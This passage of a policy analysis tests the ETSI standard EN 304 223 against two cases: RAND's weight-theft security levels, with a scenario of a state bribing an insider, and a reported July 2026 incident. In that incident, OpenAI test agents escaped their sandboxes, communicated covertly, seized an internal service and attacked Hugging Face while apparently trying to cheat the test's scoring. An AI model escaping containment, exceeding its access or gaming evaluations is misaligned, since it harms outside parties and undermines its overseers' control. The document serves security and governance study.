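OpenAI and Anthropic later received further questions about the summer's incidents. Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent the questions on the Friday before ECO's report of 9 November, while Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says the Commission contacted both companies in October. There may have been more than one round of questions. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security practices.

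Virkkunen also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies did not always know what their agents were doing. This supports the case for outside checks, because a provider cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

In early December, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Any proceedings could raise the question of whether the AI Act's research exemptions apply, since the agents escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

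None of these accounts mentions an ETSI standard or an ENISA report, and there is no good evidence that the Commission uses either as a reference for Article 55. The Commission's August questions seem closer to the EU code. Mondaq describes their focus as protection against physical, human and AI-related risks, which matches the code's measures on data centres, staff and models that escape. According to Mätzler, the AI Office also expected providers to have signed the code or to be following its chapters in another way. A provider that had prepared only for an assessment against EN 304 223 would have had little to say in response to questions about dishonest staff.

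## Two attacks on frontier models tested against the baselines

A laboratory could meet every mandatory requirement in EN 304 223 and still not be sure of stopping an amateur from stealing its model weights, let alone a state with help from an insider. The standard is more relevant to models that attack other companies' systems during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Several of its requirements address weaknesses that contributed to that incident, but OpenAI could have argued beforehand that it met most of those requirements.

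### RAND's attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, which the EU Code of Practice gives as an example of guidance, deals only with the theft and copying of weights. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for it, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six national security officials. It built its framework in four steps:

1. Sort attackers into five classes on a single scale that combines money, skills, staff, existing access and infrastructure. The top class extends to operations comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge.
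2. List 38 attack routes in nine categories. They include stolen passwords, software vulnerabilities, poorly protected copies of the weights, compromised suppliers, physical break-ins, and bribery or extortion of staff.
3. Ask the experts how feasible each route is for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5.
4. Define a security level for each class, with the minimum measures a developer would probably need to reach it.

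A measure generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the route it blocks. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it. Eight routes are probably feasible only for the top two classes of attacker, so a company that prepares only for criminals does not need to defend against those routes.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of measures it adds |
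|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication; encryption of weights on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Hardware security keys; outside security reviews; monitoring of copies of the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access; interfaces that make weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
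| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those serving customers; supervised access for everyone |

A system that would probably stop a single attack may not stop every attack in a series. If each of 20 independent attempts had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64%.

The levels come from expert judgement, not from tests of real systems. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about stronger protection. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not specify which level a particular model needs, so a developer or regulator still has to choose the level.

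### Later work on the levels

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended the framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It listed 44 attack routes and defined five further levels. A spy can learn an important technique from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so the main defence it proposes is to limit how many people know the whole technique. EN 304 223 has no provision for such secrets beyond general duties to secure assets.

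The EU Code of Practice also has much in common with RAND's higher levels. RAND lists the code's 802.1x standard for network access under SL3, and its confidential computing and tests of staff integrity under SL4. But signatories can replace listed measures and have to use confidential computing only where appropriate, so following the code does not guarantee that they reach either level.

In mid-2024, RAND considered confidential computing promising but not ready for production use. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a later guide to AI security, lists products from AMD, Intel, Google, Microsoft and others. This suggests that developers now have more options, but the list does not show that any of these products would protect a frontier model against an attack by a state.

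### A state with help from an insider

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants to steal the 2,000-gigabyte model from the earlier examples and bribes one of the developer's administrators. If the developer's security is at SL2, the administrator might be able to steal the model without much technical help. RAND left insiders out of SL2 and called them one of the biggest risks to a system that has reached that level.

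At SL3, he would need a colleague's approval for sensitive access and could use the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. The intelligence service could try to recruit the colleague too, or attack the software. RAND assumes that leading states have access to many software vulnerabilities that the public does not know about.

For this reason, RAND wants the most important restrictions at SL4 to be in hardware. If the invented specification's cap of 20 gigabytes a day is a software setting, an intelligence service that takes control of the server can remove it, and the administrator could then copy the whole model in about 27 minutes over a fast connection. A limit built into the hardware would still apply. But the experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and interfere with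 legitimate work.

Under SL5, the weights would sit on a network with no outside connection, and someone would watch everyone who handled them. But a company that sells access to its model also needs copies on servers that can answer customers. RAND called for more research on how to protect those copies at SL5.

EN 304 223 requires none of these specific measures. Its requirement for least privilege in development environments might reduce the number of administrators who could reach the weights, and the logs it requires might help investigators identify an administrator who copied them. However, if a state already had the weights, the later dismissal of its informant would do it little harm.

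### The level a conforming laboratory could be sure of

The following argument is based on comparing the wording of RAND's and ETSI's texts, but neither organisation makes it. A hypothetical laboratory meets every "shall" in EN 304 223, ignores every "should" and chooses the least demanding defensible reading of each provision. The first step is to compare its duties with RAND's minimum measures for SL1.

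| Measure for SL1 | Closest requirement in EN 304 223 | Does the requirement guarantee the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security training | AI security training and awareness for all staff (5.1.1-1, 5.1.1-2) | Largely |
| Basic ability to respond to incidents | A tested incident plan (5.2.2-5) | Largely |
| Checks on software before use | Risk assessment of external components (5.1.2-4) | Yes |
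| Least privilege | Least privilege in development environments (5.2.2-3) | Only in those environments |
| Multi-factor authentication | "Appropriate measures" for access (5.2.2-1) | No |
| Best-effort encryption of weights | "Proportionate protections" (5.2.1-4.2) | No |
| Regular updates of the company's own software | Security updates for the AI system (5.4.1-1) | No |

The laboratory could omit the last three measures and still conform. It could argue that passwords are appropriate and that a restricted folder is proportionate, and the standard has no binding text that an assessor could use to refute this. The laboratory would then not meet RAND's minimum for SL1, so it could not be sure of reaching any of RAND's security levels.

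This reading is harsh, because a competent assessor would probably not accept passwords alone as appropriate for a frontier model, and might require all of the measures for SL1. Even then, the laboratory could not be sure of reaching SL2, because RAND's list for that level includes mandatory outside reviews, whereas EN 304 223 only recommends independent testers. SL3 is further away, since the standard has no provision on dishonest staff.

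If the laboratory also followed every "should", it would have independent testers and staff who analyse its logs, but this would not add an explicit requirement for encryption or multi-factor authentication.

This argument is about what conformity guarantees, not how secure frontier developers actually are. In the full report on algorithmic insights, RAND suggested that most of them might already follow the industry practices behind its lower security levels. A developer with good security could easily conform to EN 304 223 and reach SL2 or higher, but its certificate would look the same as one issued to a developer that conformed without reaching even SL1.

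The comparison also treats RAND's lists as requirements, although RAND meant them as a starting point. A laboratory might stop amateurs by other means, but it would then need evidence that those means worked, and conformity with EN 304 223 would not provide that evidence.

### The July 2026 incident

Provisions on theft are of limited use when the attacker is the developer's own model. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It ran them as agents in sandboxes and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. Most of the attack activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, but its GPT-5.6 Sol model was also involved.

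About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the agents obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face.

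No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

The table combines dates from the technical report and the shorter OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

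| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the test but decide not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes an internal service crash, and OpenAI discovers that they have taken control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests after making repairs |
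| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack and inform Hugging Face |

The evidence for the early warnings comes mainly from OpenAI itself. METR's team spent six days at the company and reviewed almost no transcripts from before 7 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR stated that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where noted. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. But OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had failed to act on several warnings.

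### Whether EN 304 223 covers a model under test

EN 304 223 covers companies that test unreleased models, because its research exclusion applies only to academics. ETSI defines a developer as anyone responsible for creating or adapting an AI model, whether or not they release it. So the developer's duties on permissions, separate environments and incident plans would have applied to OpenAI's prototype.

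Other provisions are less certain to apply. Provision 5.2.5-1 requires a security assessment only for models and systems that developers release to system operators or end-users, so OpenAI could have argued that the provision did not cover a prototype in a laboratory test.

The duty to log system and user actions, 5.4.2-1, applies only to system operators. OpenAI could count as a system operator because it was running the prototype on its own infrastructure. But 5.2.5-2 requires system operators to test a system before deploying it. If running a model in a test counted as deployment, the test itself would have required an earlier test. ETSI presumably did not intend this, so the logging duty may not have applied.

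Provision 5.1.2-3 partly fills this gap by requiring developers to keep an audit trail that covers the operation of their models and supports incident response. An assessor could use it to ask for records of the tests, but it does not specify what the records must contain.

### The provisions that might have helped

OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials for an internal service so that they could install software. In May, agents used these credentials to leave messages for one another, without exploiting any vulnerability. Provision 5.1.2-6 allows an AI system only the permissions it needs to function. An assessor could have objected that the agents did not need to share credentials, and OpenAI could have replied that the agents needed the service for their work.

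Stricter permissions would probably not have prevented the incident on their own. METR found that in July the agents could communicate even when they had only the minimal permissions needed to install software. The provision also limits what a company grants to an AI system, not what the system obtains by exploiting a flaw. Its requirement to assess the risks might have helped more, but only if OpenAI had treated the agents as capable attackers.

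Provision 5.2.2-3 requires separate environments for development, with technical controls to "ensure" separation. OpenAI had sandboxes and network controls, which it could have presented as evidence of conformity before July. After the attack, an assessor could say that the controls had not ensured separation. A specification would have been more useful if it had exposed the weakness before the agents did, for example by requiring a skilled team to try to escape the sandbox.

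ETSI explains this provision as a way to keep non-public training data inside the development environment. It does not mention keeping a model inside or specify how many barriers there should be. OpenAI now uses two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work. RAND's lists include two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, though RAND designed them to stop thieves rather than AI agents.

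OpenAI's staff made the main error on 27 June, when they underestimated the information they had and allowed the test to continue. The monitoring tool had already raised an alert, and they had traced the activity to the test. More logging would therefore not have corrected the error, and analysing logs, as 5.4.2-2 recommends, would not have been enough either.

Provision 5.2.2-5, on incident management plans, comes closest to addressing this problem. OpenAI already had an AI safety incident response plan, but the managers who led the response in July did not know how significant the messages between agents were, even though another team had seen some in May. A realistic exercise might have revealed that information was not reaching the right people. The provision requires companies to test their plans, but a company could conform after rehearsing only its response to a stolen password or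 a server failure.

OpenAI's new rules are much more specific. If its safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert from a system that monitors a model's reasoning, and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. A similar rule would probably have stopped the test after the June alert, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, because staff had established that the activity was real. OpenAI also claims its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but METR did not check this.

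None of the four provisions requires a developer to warn an outside company that the developer's model has attacked it. Provision 5.3.1-3 recommends support for end-users and affected entities after an incident, but Hugging Face was not an end-user of the prototype, and ETSI's definition of affected entities, read literally, excludes anyone an AI system affects directly.

A designer could treat an untrusted agent as one of the hostile tenants in ETSI's specification for AI computing platforms. But the specification does not mention agents, and it mainly protects the platform and its customers, not other companies on the internet.

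### A baseline as a reference point

One could reply in both cases that ETSI wrote its baseline for every organisation, not to defend against intelligence services or groups of escaped agents. This reply is convincing for theft by a state, because a small firm cannot build an isolated network where everyone's access is supervised, and RAND doubted that even frontier developers could reach SL5 in 2024.

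RAND's reason for using levels supports this division of work. RAND accepted that organisations can set their own security requirements when they mainly risk their own money, but wanted a common scale for cases where a failure could harm society.

The reply is weaker for the July incident. The agents were unusually capable, but the weaknesses included shared credentials, insufficient isolation and an alert that staff did not take seriously enough. OpenAI concluded that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remained "as vital as ever". All three belong in a baseline, and EN 304 223 covers them to some extent. It could have required more without becoming a standard only for frontier developers. For instance, it could have required every company that tests agents to decide in advance who can stop a test and when they must do so.

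The AI Office can therefore use EN 304 223 to identify serious omissions. A frontier developer that has no incident plan or has never assessed its agents' permissions would fail a standard that small firms can meet, and should have to explain why. But a developer can pass and still be unprepared for either attack.

For theft, the AI Office could ask the developer to name a RAND level and provide evidence of having reached it. RAND's report on regimes that enforce security standards in other high-risk industries suggests that this would require four elements: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. EN 304 223 supplies some of the requirements, but not the staff to check them or the power to penalise a developer that falls short.

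RAND's levels concern the theft of weights, so they would not be enough for agents that escape. Developers would also need to be required to contain their models, with tests based on what agents have done. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models involved. Their findings could give assessors realistic scenarios for testing a sandbox or an incident plan.
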